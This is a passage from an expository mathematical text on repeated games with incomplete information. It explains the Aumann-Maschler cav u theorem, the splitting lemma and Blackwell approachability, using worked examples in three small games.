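In Games A and B, one of the two groupings reaches the value. In Game C, both give 0, although Renault shows that the game's value is 1. No i.i.d. strategy secures a positive amount in Game C in the long run.

This is surprising, because player 1 can easily secure 1 at the first stage without fully revealing the state. Player 1 can play Top with probability 3/4 in state a and 1/4 in state b. Right then gives player 1 2(3/4 − 1/4) = 1, and the other columns give 2. After seeing one row, player 2 has a posterior of only 3/4 for the likelier state.

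Drawing again with the same probabilities causes trouble for player 1. Each Top multiplies the odds of state a by 3, and each Bottom divides them by 3. If Top has come up m more times than Bottom, the odds are 3^m to 1. The posterior probability of state a is then 3/4 for m = 1, 9/10 for m = 2, and 27/28 for m = 3.

Player 2's best reply is to play Right if the two rows have come up equally often, Middle if Top has come up more often, and Left if Bottom has. Right has an expected payoff of 1 in either state. With Middle or Left, player 2 loses nothing if the more frequent row points to the true state, and 4 if it points to the wrong one. Player 2's columns do not influence what player 1 will reveal, so player 2 has no reason to sacrifice anything now for later stages.

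| Stage | Player 2's chance of misjudging the state beforehand | Expected payoff at this stage | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| 11 | 4.9% | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 21 | 0.9% | 0.03 | 0.28 |

(The chance of misjudging assumes that player 2 names the likelier state and tosses a coin if the two are equally likely.)

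Player 1 loses nothing at the second stage, because Middle and Right are equally good for player 2 at a posterior of 3/4. After that the payoff falls quickly. In an endless game, most of the earlier rows point to the wrong state at one stage on average, and the earlier rows are tied at two stages on average, counting the first. Player 1 expects 4 at each stage of the first kind and 1 at each stage of the second, for a total of 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6. Full use of the secret would have earned a total of 2, so the mixed strategy is better, but the average payoff per stage goes to zero under both.

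### How fast redrawn actions give the state away

There is a simple bound on player 2's chance of error that works for other probabilities too. For equally likely states, the chance of misjudging the state is half the sum, over all possible sequences of rows, of the smaller of the sequence's probabilities in the two states. The smaller of two numbers is never larger than the square root of their product. Since the draws are independent given the state, the sum of these square roots over all sequences of t rows is ρ^t, where

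ρ = Σ √(x_a(i) x_b(i)),

summed over the rows i. So the chance of error after t stages is at most ρ^t/2.

In Game C with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, ρ is √3/2, about 0.866. After 20 stages the bound is 2.8 per cent, about three times the exact figure of 0.9 per cent. If player 1 uses the secret fully, ρ is 0 and player 2 learns the secret in a single stage. If player 1 uses it only slightly, as with 0.51 and 0.49 in Game B, ρ is about 0.9998 and player 2 needs thousands of stages to learn it. But ρ equals 1 only if the two mixed actions are identical.

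This is a case of the Chernoff bound from statistics. The general version replaces the square root with whichever weighted geometric mean gives the lowest bound, which in this symmetric example is the square root. *Distinguishability and Accessible Information in Quantum Theory* explains that the bound holds for every number of observations, not only in the limit. According to *Chernoff information of exponential families* (2011), it also gives the best exponent any guessing method can achieve. Player 1 therefore cannot hope that the true error falls at a slower exponential rate than the bound does.

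### Changing the probabilities over time

Since the problem is that player 1 keeps revealing more, it is natural to try revealing less and less. Suppose the probabilities of Top may change from stage to stage, but depend only on the state and the number of the stage. Call the difference between the two probabilities at a stage the gap. In Game C there are two possibilities:

- The squares of the gaps add up to a finite total. The gap then goes to zero. Player 2 plays Right throughout, which has an expected payoff of twice the gap, so the average payoff goes to zero too.
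- The squares of the gaps add up to infinity. At each stage, the factor ρ is at most 1 minus a quarter of the squared gap, so the product of these factors goes to zero. Player 2's chance of misjudging the state goes to zero with it, and so does the payoff.

Independent play therefore still fails if player 1 gradually stops using the secret. Player 1's later rows have to depend on earlier ones. If player 1 draws a row once with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 and then keeps playing it, the posterior stays between 1/4 and 3/4, and player 1 secures 1 at every stage.

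A player who draws a row once and keeps it has the same probability of playing each row at any single stage as one who redraws every time. Jacquemet and Koessler also ran a rescaled version of Game C, and in the first four stages of its five-stage games informed subjects chose the matching row 80, 75, 73 and 66 per cent of the time, close to the 75 per cent that the theory recommends. But these frequencies are for each stage separately, regardless of what the same subject had played before, so they fit both strategies equally well. Keeping the row secures 1 at every stage of Game C, while redrawing secures an average of about 0.73 over five stages.

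## What is the game worth, and how does the informed player secure it?

The Aumann-Maschler theorem shows that the long-run value, or uniform value, of every game in the standard model is cav u(p) at prior p. This implies that player 1 cannot do better in Game C, in the long run, than by drawing a row once and keeping it.

Here u(p) is the value of the average game, which player 1 can secure by ignoring the state. The function cav u is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. A function is concave if a straight line between two points of its graph never runs above the graph. With two states, cav u looks like a string pulled tight over the graph of u from p = 0 to p = 1, lying on the hills and running straight across the valleys.

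### The two functions in the three games

In Game A, the payoff in the average game is −(1 − p) at (Top, Left), −p at (Bottom, Right), and 0 otherwise. If player 1 plays Top with probability p, both columns yield −p(1 − p), which is the value u(p). It is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1, and −1/4 at p = 1/2. The straight line joining the endpoints of the graph lies above it in between, so cav u is 0 at every prior.

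In Game B, u(p) = p(1 − p) is concave, so cav u equals u.

The average game in Game C is:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4p | 4(1 − p) | 4p − 2 |
| Bottom | 4p | 4(1 − p) | 2 − 4p |

When p is at least 1/2, Top is at least as good as Bottom in every column, so u(p) is the smallest number in the top row. That is 4p − 2 up to p = 3/4 and 4(1 − p) beyond it. The graph of u is symmetric about p = 1/2, so it looks like an M. It climbs from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1/4, drops to 0 at p = 1/2, climbs back to 1 at p = 3/4, and falls to 0 at p = 1. The string runs level between the two peaks.

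| | u(p) | cav u(p) | u(1/2) | cav u(1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | −p(1 − p) | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Game B | p(1 − p) | p(1 − p) | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Game C | M-shaped, with peaks of 1 at 1/4 and 3/4 | 4p up to 1/4, then 1 up to 3/4, then 4(1 − p) | 0 | 1 |

If neither player knew the state, the repeated game would be worth u(p). In the long run, player 1's private information is therefore worth the difference between the two functions. At prior 1/2, the information is worth 1/4 per stage in Game A, nothing in Game B and 1 in Game C.

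### Splitting the prior

At prior 1/2, Game C starts at the bottom of the M's dip, and player 1 would much rather be at one of the peaks. Player 1 cannot change the prior but can change player 2's posterior, and Aumann and Maschler's splitting lemma states exactly which posteriors player 1 can induce.

Suppose player 1 draws a message s from a finite list, with probability x_k(s) in state k. The total probability of the message is

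λ_s = Σ p(k) x_k(s),

summed over the states k. By Bayes' rule, someone who sees the message and knows these probabilities has the posterior

p_s(k) = p(k) x_k(s) / λ_s.

If we multiply both sides by λ_s and sum over the messages, the right-hand side becomes p(k), because the probabilities x_k(s) add up to 1 in each state. Player 2's posteriors, weighted by the probability of each message, therefore average to the prior.

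The splitting lemma is the converse. Take any posteriors p_s and any positive weights λ_s that add up to 1, such that the weighted average of the posteriors is the prior. Then player 1 can produce exactly these posteriors, with exactly these probabilities, by drawing the message in state k with probability

x_k(s) = λ_s p_s(k) / p(k).

(A state with prior probability 0 never occurs, so its probabilities do not matter.) The proof is a matter of checking three things:

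1. In each state the probabilities add up to 1, because Σ λ_s p_s(k) = p(k).
2. The total probability of message s is Σ p(k) x_k(s) = λ_s Σ p_s(k) = λ_s.
3. By Bayes' rule, the posterior after s is p(k) x_k(s)/λ_s, which is p_s(k).

To move from a prior of 1/2 to the two peaks of Game C, player 1 needs posteriors of 3/4 and 1/4, each with weight 1/2. The formula gives the first message a probability of (1/2 × 3/4)/(1/2) = 3/4 in state a and (1/2 × 1/4)/(1/2) = 1/4 in state b, which match the earlier probabilities for Top.

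With a prior of 0.4, player 1 can aim for the same two posteriors, but with different weights. Since 0.3 × 3/4 + 0.7 × 1/4 = 0.4, player 1 should send the first message 30 per cent of the time overall. This means sending it with probability 0.3 × 0.75/0.4 = 0.5625 in state a and 0.3 × 0.25/0.6 = 0.125 in state b.

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) apply the same construction to a sender who chooses what evidence a receiver will see, such as a prosecutor who designs an investigation and must report its result to a judge. They call Aumann and Maschler's problem mathematically analogous to theirs because the informed player's first actions do not affect the long-run average payoff and can therefore serve purely as a signal.

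### The draw-once strategy

The lemma leads directly to a strategy for player 1:

1. Choose posteriors p_s and weights λ_s that average to the prior.
2. Before the first stage, look at the state and draw s with the probabilities in the lemma.
3. From then on, ignore the state. At every stage, play an optimal mixed action of the average game at p_s, with fresh draws.

This secures Σ λ_s u(p_s) at every stage, for the same reason as when player 1 revealed only a group of states. Tomala proves this in *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion* (2021), using an auxiliary game in which player 1 announces s before play begins. Player 1 then gets at least u(p_s) at each stage, and keeping s private cannot lower this guarantee.

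Player 1 doesn't need player 2 to learn s quickly, or at all. This matters when player 1 has few rows or when step 3 calls for randomising, because player 2 may then be unable to infer s from the first row player 1 plays.

It remains to choose the posteriors. The best choice gives

max Σ λ_s u(p_s),

where the maximum is over all ways of splitting the prior, and this number is cav u(p). To see why, call the maximum f(p). It is at least u(p), because player 1 may leave the prior as it is. It is concave, because splitting a prior and then splitting the results is just another way of splitting the prior. And no concave function g that is nowhere below u can be smaller than f, since g(p) ≥ Σ λ_s g(p_s) ≥ Σ λ_s u(p_s) for every split. So f is the smallest such function. The best split never needs more posteriors than there are states.

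We can also prove the same lower bound without constructing a strategy. *Full Information on One Side* (Sorin and Zamir, 2015) proves that, for a general class of games with one informed player, the amount this player can secure is a concave function of the prior. In the n-stage game that amount is v_n(p), which is at least u(p), so by concavity it is also at least cav u(p). Concavity also means that giving player 2 information about the state before play cannot help player 1 on average.

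Here is what the draw-once strategy does in Game C at prior 1/2:

| Row drawn and kept | Probability | Posterior of state a | Expected payoff against Left, Middle, Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3, 1, 1 |
| Bottom | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1, 3, 1 |

Player 2 cannot push the expected payoff below 1 at any stage, whichever row comes up. Player 1 therefore secures 1 in games of any length and in discounted games.

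This strategy does badly for player 1 in some plays of the game. In state a, the draw gives Bottom with probability 1/4, and player 1 must then play Bottom forever. If player 2 always replies with Right, player 1 loses 2 at every stage, although Top would earn 2. The strategy does not let player 1 switch because, if its rule were to switch to Top in state a after a while, continuing to play Bottom would reveal that the state is b. Player 2 would then reply with Left and lose nothing.

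### Why keeping the row works and redrawing it doesn't

Both strategies start the same way and first differ at the second stage. If the first row was Top, a player 1 who keeps it plays Top in both states, so player 2 learns nothing from the second row, whereas a player 1 who redraws gives player 2 new evidence about the state.

Player 1's long-run payoff depends on where the posterior settles. Once it has almost stopped moving, player 1 is hardly using the secret any more, and a player 2 who knows the posterior can hold player 1 to about the value of u there. If player 1 keeps the row, the posterior stays at one of the two peaks of the M, where u is 1. If player 1 redraws the row, the posterior moves past the peak to 0 or 1, where u is 0. If player 1 ignores the secret, the posterior stays in the dip, where u is also 0.

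This also explains the limit on i.i.d. strategies. They can only reveal a distinction between states completely or hide it forever, so they cannot leave player 2 permanently three-quarters sure of the state.

In Game C, a completely predictable row is safe because, at a posterior of 3/4, playing Top with certainty is optimal in the average game. In matching pennies, by contrast, a player who reuses one draw loses nearly every stage. Two fair coin tosses are enough to make the 3/4 draw in Game C, and player 1 needs no further randomness however long the game lasts. In Game B, the optimal action at prior 1/2 is mixed, so player 1 has to draw afresh at every stage.

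### When to reveal everything, nothing or a part

With two states, the graphs show how much player 1 should reveal. If the string touches the graph of u at the prior, player 1 should reveal nothing. If the string is above the graph there, player 1 should split the prior into the two points where that stretch of string meets the graph.

In Game A, those points are 0 and 1 at every prior strictly between them. Player 1 should reveal the state completely by playing Top in state a and Bottom in state b at every stage. This secures 0, the highest payoff in either matrix, and player 2 cannot exploit the knowledge. Tomala gives an even simpler case, in which player 1 gets 1 for the right row and 0 for the wrong one, whatever player 2 does. In that case, u(p) is the larger of p and 1 − p, and full disclosure secures 1.

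In Game B, by contrast, u is strictly concave, so every split of the prior lowers the average of u. At prior 1/2, moving to posteriors of 3/4 and 1/4 would reduce the long-run payoff from 1/4 to 3/16, and full disclosure would reduce it to 0.

In Game C, if the prior p is 1/4 or less, player 1 should ignore the secret and always play Bottom, which secures 4p. If p is 3/4 or more, player 1 should always play Top, which secures 4(1 − p). For p between 1/4 and 3/4, player 1 should split the prior into posteriors of 1/4 and 3/4. The value is 1 throughout this range, because p affects only how often each posterior comes up.

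With three states, the graph of u is a surface over a triangle of possible priors, and the string becomes a sheet. The sheet is harder to draw, but we can still check whether a proposed split is best. In the three-state version of Game B with the extra row Out, the best i.i.d. strategy revealed whether the state was c and secured 1/2. The linear function (q_a + q_b)/4 + q_c of the prior q equals 1/2 when each state has probability 1/3, and it is nowhere below u. This is because if player 2 plays Left with probability q_b/(q_a + q_b), player 1's average-game payoff is at most the larger of q_a q_b/(q_a + q_b) and q_c, and the first is at most (q_a + q_b)/4. (If q_a and q_b are both 0, the function and u are both 1.) A linear function is concave, so cav u cannot exceed it, and the long-run value is 1/2.

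None of these solutions requires player 1 to release information gradually. Castellon Koltun and colleagues show that a single release at the start secures as much as any strategy can, both for long-run averages and for other payoffs that depend only on long-run play. They argue that player 1 would gain nothing by holding some of the information back, since player 2 could wait until all of it was out and play optimally from then on, and the earlier stages would not affect the payoff.

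### Why player 1 cannot secure more

The other half of the theorem must show that player 1 cannot do better in the long run with any strategy, including one that releases information in tiny amounts over thousands of stages. Because the n-stage game has a value, it is enough to find, for each strategy of player 1, a reply that keeps the average payoff down. As Sorin writes in his review, the minimax theorem lets us assume that player 2 knows player 1's strategy. Player 2 can then calculate the posterior after every history.

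Renault uses a reply in which player 2 plays, at each stage, an optimal mixed action of the average game at the current posterior. The proof compares what player 1 gains from the secret with how far the posterior moves.

#### The posterior does not drift

Suppose that after some history the posterior is q, and that player 1 is about to play row i with probability x_k(i) in state k. From player 2's point of view, the probability of row i is the average

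x̄(i) = Σ q(k) x_k(i).

After row i, the probability of state k becomes q(k) x_k(i)/x̄(i). Weighting this by x̄(i) and summing over the rows gives q(k). So the expected next posterior equals the current one, which makes the posterior a martingale. Renault describes this as a general property of Bayesian learning: "the expectation of what I will know tomorrow is what I know today".

Under the redrawing strategy in Game C, for example, when the posterior of state a is 3/4, the next row is Top with probability 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8. The posterior rises to 9/10 with probability 5/8 and falls to 1/2 with probability 3/8, so its expected value is 5/8 × 9/10 + 3/8 × 1/2 = 3/4.

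#### Its total movement is limited

Write p_t(k) for the posterior probability of state k after t stages. Because the posterior doesn't drift, the expected square of each step is simply the increase in the expected square of the posterior:

E[(p_{t+1}(k) − p_t(k))²] = E[p_{t+1}(k)²] − E[p_t(k)²].

When we add this up over n stages, everything cancels except the last term and the first, which leaves E[p_n(k)²] − p(k)². A probability is never smaller than its own square, and the expected value of p_n(k) is p(k). So the expected sum of the squared steps is at most

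p(k) − p(k)² = p(k)(1 − p(k)),

however long the game is. Player 1 has a fixed budget of movement. In Game C at prior 1/2, the budget for state a is 1/4. A player 1 who keeps the row spends 1/16 of a unit at the first stage and nothing afterwards. One who redraws spends the same 1/16 at first, another 3/80 at the second stage, and in the end the whole 1/4.

The proof bounds the average size of a step by applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the budget for squared steps. An average of sizes is never larger than the square root of the average of their squares, so the expected average step for state k over n stages is at most √(p(k)(1 − p(k))/n).

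#### Using the secret means moving the posterior

If player 1 played the average action x̄ in every state, player 2's reply would hold the expected payoff to u(q) or less. Player 1 can do better only to the extent that the true actions x_k differ from x̄. If M is the largest payoff in absolute size, the expected payoff at this stage is at most

u(q) + M Σ q(k) |x_k(i) − x̄(i)|,

where the sum now runs over all states k and all rows i.

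This sum equals the expected size of the change in the posterior. Player 1 plays row i with probability x̄(i), and seeing it changes player 2's probability of state k by |q(k) x_k(i)/x̄(i) − q(k)|. Multiplying the two gives q(k) |x_k(i) − x̄(i)|, which is the corresponding term of the sum. The sum therefore measures both how much player 1 uses the secret and how much player 2 learns.

The equivalence between not using the information and not revealing it depends on player 2 seeing the rows player 1 plays. Sorin notes that it no longer holds in the more general model of Aumann and Maschler's book, where players may see only signals about each other's actions. There, player 1 may be able to use the secret without revealing it to player 2.

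#### Putting the pieces together

At each stage, player 1's expected payoff is at most the expected value of u at the current posterior, plus M times the expected movement. The first part is at most the expected value of cav u at the posterior. Since cav u is concave and the posterior averages to the prior, this can't be more than cav u(p), by Jensen's inequality. Averaging the second part over n stages and using the bound on the movement gives

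v_n(p) ≤ cav u(p) + M Σ √(p_k(1 − p_k)) / √n,

where p_k is the prior probability of state k and the sum runs over the states. The draw-once strategy has already shown that v_n(p) is at least cav u(p) for every n. The two bounds close in on each other, so v_n(p) converges to cav u(p).

For two equally likely states, the sum of square roots is 1, so the error term is M/√n. Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't affect the comparison between x_k and x̄, so we can replace M with half the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs. The error is then at most 1/(2√n) in Game B and 3/√n in Game C. After 100 stages, player 1 can secure an average of at most 0.3 in Game B and 1.3 in Game C. After 10,000 stages, these bounds fall to 0.255 and 1.03.

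### Where the square root comes from

The gain at each stage is at most proportional to the size of the step, while the sum of the squared steps is limited. Player 1 can therefore move further in total by taking many small steps. If the squares can sum to at most 1/4, a hundred equal steps can be up to 0.05 each and add up to 5, while ten thousand can be only 0.005 each but add up to 50. By spreading the movement over the whole game, player 1 might keep increasing the total gain as the number of stages n grows. But the total grows no faster than √n, so the gain per stage still goes to zero.

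This calculation gives an upper limit on the gain, and in many games player 1 cannot come near it. In *Repeated Games and the Central Limit Theorem*, De Meyer (1993) calls Aumann and Maschler's bound on the movement rough. But he adds that Mertens and Zamir found a two-state game in which the difference between v_n(p) and cav u(p) shrinks at the rate 1/√n, so no faster rate can hold for all games.

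There are other ways to prove the upper bound. *“Cav u” and the Dual Game* derives the limit of v_n from Fenchel duality, a technique of convex analysis. Castellon Koltun and colleagues still use the posterior, but their player 2 responds to it less often, keeping a strategy that is nearly optimal for the current posterior until the posterior has moved noticeably. The posterior is a bounded martingale, so it converges with probability 1. Player 2 therefore changes strategy only finitely many times, and only the last strategy matters in the long run.

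The argument so far establishes the limit of v_n(p), but the uniform value also requires player 2 to have a single strategy that holds the average near cav u(p) against everything player 1 might do. The reply used in the proof doesn't qualify, because player 2 cannot calculate a posterior without knowing player 1's rule. Renault instead has player 2 divide the game into blocks of n stages and play an optimal n-stage strategy afresh in each block. This holds the long-run average to v_n(p), which is as close to cav u(p) as player 2 likes if the blocks are long enough.

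## Why must the uninformed player react to past play?

In Game B, player 2 can hold the long-run average payoff close to 1/4 by playing well in long blocks, but only to 1/2 by repeating a one-stage optimal mixed action. Repeating the action fails because player 2 never uses the secret, even after it is revealed. Player 1's repeated strategy had a different flaw, which was that it revealed the secret.

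### What a repeated mixed action concedes

Suppose player 2 plays the mixed action y at every stage, with fresh draws. Player 1 knows the state and can pick the best row for it, so player 2 concedes up to

Σ p(k) max_i Σ M_k(i, j) y(j)

per stage in expectation, where the first sum runs over the states k and the second over the columns j. A player 2 who plays only once faces the same expression, because there too player 1 chooses a row knowing the state. A one-stage optimal action makes it as small as possible, and the minimum is v_1(p). Repeating that action therefore concedes at most v_1(p) per stage, however long the game lasts, and no other repeated action has a better guarantee.

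In Game B, suppose player 2 plays Left with probability y. Player 1 gets y in state a by playing Top and 1 − y in state b by playing Bottom. At prior 1/2, these payoffs average 1/2 for every y. In Game C, if player 2 plays the three columns with probabilities y_L, y_M and y_R, player 1 gets 4y_L + 2y_R in state a and 4y_M + 2y_R in state b, and the average is always 2.

At prior 1/2, every mixed action is optimal for player 2 in the one-stage version of both games, including Left with certainty, so the one-stage analysis gives no reason to choose one over another. Repeating any of them concedes twice the long-run value (1/2 against 1/4 in Game B, 2 against 1 in Game C). At other priors the choice of action matters, but repeating even the best one may still concede more than the long-run value. For example, if state a has probability 0.8 in Game B, player 2 does best to repeat Right, which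 concedes 0.2, while the long-run value is 0.16.

### Varying the probabilities does not help

Perhaps player 2 could do better by changing the probabilities over time, or by drawing a whole list of columns before the game. Neither helps as long as player 2 ignores player 1's past rows:

1. Fix any strategy of player 2 that ignores those rows. At stage t it plays the columns with some overall probabilities y_t.
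2. Nothing player 1 does can change y_t. A player 1 who knows the strategy can calculate it before the game starts.
3. At stage t, player 1 plays the row that is best against y_t in the true state. The expected payoff is the expression above with y_t in place of y, and this is at least v_1(p), because v_1(p) is its minimum over all mixed actions.
4. This is true at every stage, so the expected average is at least v_1(p) too.

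Player 1 has no reason to hide information from an opponent who doesn't react to past play. In Game B, playing the first row may reveal the state, but player 2 keeps playing as before, so player 1 keeps collecting the payoff.

There was no general result of this kind for player 1. In Game B, player 1 can secure the long-run value with a suitable i.i.d. strategy. But whenever v_1(p) is greater than the long-run value, cav u(p), no i.i.d. strategy secures that value for player 2.

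If both players repeat their one-stage optimal strategies in Game B, the expected payoff is 1/2 at every stage. This makes Player 1's strategy look excellent, even though it guarantees nothing in the long run.

### Updating beliefs invites bluffing

The natural fix is for player 2 to use Bayes' rule after each stage to update the probability of state a to some q, then play an optimal action of the average game at q. In Game B, this means playing Left with probability 1 − q. The proof of the upper bound on v_n(p) used this reply, but it requires player 2 to know how likely player 1 was to choose each row in each state.

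If player 2 does not know this, they have to assume something. The table shows how player 1 can exploit three natural assumptions in Game B when the state is b. In state a, player 1 does the same with the rows exchanged.

| Player 2 assumes that player 1 | What player 1 does in state b | Long-run payoff |
|---|---|---|
| plays the row that matches the state | Top once, then Bottom forever | 1 |
| plays the matching row with probability 3/4, redrawn each time | Top three times, then Bottom and Top in turn | 0.48 |
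| ignores the secret | Bottom forever | 1/2 |

In the first case, a single Top convinces player 2 that the state is a, and player 2 switches to Right. Player 1 then earns 1 with every Bottom. This assumes that player 2 still believes the state is a after seeing Bottom, which player 2 had thought impossible in that state. Bayes' rule does not settle what player 2 should believe then, because it does not apply to events with probability zero. A player 2 who always inferred the state from the latest row would do better, but would still concede 1/2 to a player 1 who alternates.

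Under the second assumption, neither move rules out a state, and the bluff still works. In state b, playing Top three times earns player 1 nothing but raises the posterior of state a to 27/28. Player 2 then plays Right with probability 27/28, so player 1's next Bottom earns 27/28 in expectation. That Bottom lowers the posterior to 9/10, and player 1 then plays Top, which earns nothing but returns it to 27/28. Repeating these two moves earns an average of 27/56 per stage, or about 0.48. With a longer opening bluff, player 1 can bring this average as close to 1/2 as desired.

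The third assumption, that player 1 ignores the secret, is the most awkward because ignoring it is player 1's optimal strategy in the long game. A player 2 who relies on this assumption learns nothing from the rows player 1 chooses, keeps the posterior at 1/2, and so plays an i.i.d. strategy. Player 1 can then use the secret without player 2 reacting.

Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton (2014) point out in *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information* that the informed player can build an optimal strategy stage by stage from the posterior. Renault concludes that the optimal strategy of Player 2, the uninformed player, must not depend on the posterior.

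### An account for each state

Player 2 never sees the payoffs but knows all the matrices and sees both actions, so Player 2 can work out the payoff each stage would have had in each state and keep a running total for each state. In Game B, Top against Left adds 1 to the total for state a, Bottom against Right adds 1 to the total for state b, and the other two outcomes add nothing.

One of these accounts records the true payoffs. Player 2 does not know which one, but does not need to know if every account stays low. Suppose that, whatever player 1 does, player 2 can keep the long-run average in account a at or below a target c_a and the long-run average in account b at or below a target c_b. Then the expected long-run payoff is at most p c_a + (1 − p) c_b.

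This also protects player 2 against bluffing. In state b, player 1 can play Top to mislead player 2, but gains only from actual payoffs, all of which appear in account b.

Player 2 can hold the accounts to y and 1 − y by repeating one mixed action in Game B, but these always add up to 1. To reach the long-run value at prior 1/2, player 2 must hold both accounts to 1/4.

Suppose player 2 could see, before each stage, the overall probability x that player 1 will play Top. Player 2 could then play Left with probability 1 − x, making the expected entry x(1 − x) in both accounts, which is never more than 1/4. If there were only one account, player 2 would not need to see x, because by von Neumann's theorem some fixed mixed action would do just as well. With two accounts the theorem no longer helps, because no single probability y of playing Left makes both y and 1 − y as small as 1/4.

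When the game is repeated, player 2 does not need to see player 1's mixed action in advance. This follows from a theorem in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (Blackwell, 1956). A set of payoff vectors is approachable for a player who can bring the average vector as close to the set as desired, and keep it there, against every strategy of the opponent. A closed convex set is approachable if, for each mixed action of the opponent, the player has some reply whose expected payoff vector lies in the set. The replies with 1 − x meet this condition, so player 2 can hold both accounts in Game B to 1/4 in the long run.

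### Choosing the targets

Not every pair of targets is feasible. Pei (2021), in *Repeated Incomplete Information Games without Discounting*, gives the exact condition: player 2 can enforce the targets c_k if and only if

Σ q(k) c_k ≥ u(q) for every prior q.

The condition is necessary. If it fails at some q, player 1 can ignore the true state and repeat an optimal action of the average game at q. The average of the accounts, weighted by q, then has an expected value of at least u(q), however long the game lasts. This is more than the weighted average of the targets, so at least one account must end up above its target. By Blackwell's theorem, the condition is also sufficient.

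With two states, the left-hand side is a straight line over the interval of priors, with height c_b at q = 0 and c_a at q = 1. The condition requires this line to stay on or above the graph of u. Player 2 concedes the line's height at the actual prior p, so player 2 should choose the line that is lowest at p among those that meet the condition. That line touches the graph of cav u at p, so player 2 concedes cav u(p).

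Player 1 reached cav u(p) from below by splitting the prior and averaging values of u, and Player 2 reaches it from above by lowering a line until it touches the graph of cav u.

| | Target in state a | Target in state b | Weighted by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A, prior 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Game B, prior 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Game B, prior 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Game C, prior 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

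In Game B the targets are (1 − p)² in state a and p² in state b. When state a is much more likely, player 2 keeps the loss there small and accepts a large loss in state b. Where the string has a corner, several lines touch it, so player 2 can choose between different pairs of targets. In Game C at prior 1/4, for example, player 2 concedes 1 on average with targets of 1 and 1, and also with targets of 4 and 0, which player 2 can enforce by always playing Left.

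### The rule for the next action

Aumann and Maschler proved that player 2 can secure cav u(p) in the long run. Kohlberg (1975), in *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information*, constructed an explicit optimal strategy for the infinitely repeated game, based on approachability. In the form that Tomala gives it, player 2 proceeds as follows before each stage:

1. For each state, subtract the target from the average in that state's account. If the result is positive, it is the excess. If not, the excess is zero.
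2. If every excess is zero, play any column.
3. Otherwise, divide each excess by the sum of all of them. This gives weights that add up to 1.
4. Play an optimal mixed action of the average game, with these weights in place of the prior.

Suppose the averages in Game B are 0.35 in state a and 0.30 in state b. With targets of 1/4, the excesses are 0.10 and 0.05, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The payoff in the average game is then 2/3 at (Top, Left), 1/3 at (Bottom, Right), and 0 otherwise. Player 2 makes the two rows equally good by playing Left with probability 1/3.

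If player 1 plays Top, the expected entries are 1/3 in account a and 0 in account b. If player 1 plays Bottom, they are 0 and 2/3. Player 2 therefore doesn't push both accounts down at once, since 2/3 is well above the target. But the average of the entries, with weights 2/3 and 1/3, is 2/9 in both rows. This is below 1/4, so the weighted average of the accounts, which matters most here, moves back towards its target.

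The weights measure player 2's excess losses in each state. Player 2 uses them as if they were a posterior, which they resemble, but they don't measure how likely each state is. Player 2 can calculate them without knowing anything about player 1's strategy. The prior matters only for choosing the targets.

Suppose player 1 always plays Top in Game B, and player 2 chooses Left whenever there is no excess. The first stage adds 1 to account a. All the weight is now on state a, so player 2 plays Right for three stages, until the average has fallen back to 1/4, and then plays Left again. Player 2 therefore plays Left once every four stages, and player 1 averages 1/4 in state a instead of the 1/2 player 1 would get if player 2 repeated an even mixture.

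In Game C, suppose player 1 again always plays Top, and player 2 chooses Right when there is no excess. The first stage puts 2 in account a and −2 in account b. Player 2 responds to the excess in state a with Middle, which adds 0 to account a and 4 to account b. After two stages both accounts hold 2, an average of exactly 1 per stage, and the cycle repeats. If player 1 always plays Bottom, player 2 alternates between Right and Left with the same result.

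Unlike player 1's draw-once strategy, player 2's strategy has no short written form. Gilpin and Sandholm describe it as a procedure that requires solving at most one matrix game per stage, which a computer can do quickly by linear programming. Player 2 has to remember only one average for each state and the number of stages played, far less than a general strategy requires.

### Why the excess shrinks

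The averages in the accounts are the coordinates of a point, one for each state. The points that meet all the targets form a region with a corner at (c_a, c_b). Let d_t be the point's distance from this region after t stages, equal to the square root of the sum of the squared excesses. Let D be the largest distance between any two of the game's payoff vectors.

The proof follows the total distance t·d_t instead of the average:

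1. The next stage adds one new payoff vector to the totals. The square of the new total distance is at most the sum of three terms: the square of the old one, the square of the new vector's distance from the nearest point of the region, and twice a product of the two movements.
2. The product is the sum, over the states, of t times the excess times the difference between the new payoff and the target.
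3. Because the weights are proportional to the excesses, the sign of this sum depends on the weighted average of the new payoffs minus the weighted average of the targets. Player 2 is playing an optimal action of the average game at the weights q, so the expected value of the first is at most u(q). The condition on the targets says that the second is at least u(q). The expected product is therefore zero or negative.
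4. That leaves the two squares. The one from the new stage has an expected value of at most D², so the square of the total distance grows by at most D² per stage in expectation.

After n stages, the expected value of n²d_n² is at most nD². The expected distance is therefore at most D/√n. No account's expected average can be further above its target than that, so

expected average payoff ≤ cav u(p) + D/√n.

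The total overshoot may keep growing, but only about as fast as √n, like a random walk, so the average overshoot over n stages is of order 1/√n. Renault also shows that the distance goes to zero with probability one, so player 2 does not rely on good runs offsetting bad ones.

In Game B the payoff vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so D is √2. At prior 1/2, the bound on the average payoff is 0.391 after 100 stages and 0.264 after 10,000. From the 33rd stage on, it is below the average of 1/2 that results from repeating a mixed action. The bounds on v_n(p) were somewhat tighter, but player 2 may need a different strategy for each n to reach v_n(p) itself, whereas the strategy here is the same for every n. It also improves on playing in blocks, which requires player 2 to fix a block length in advance and never brings the average payoff below the value of a single block.

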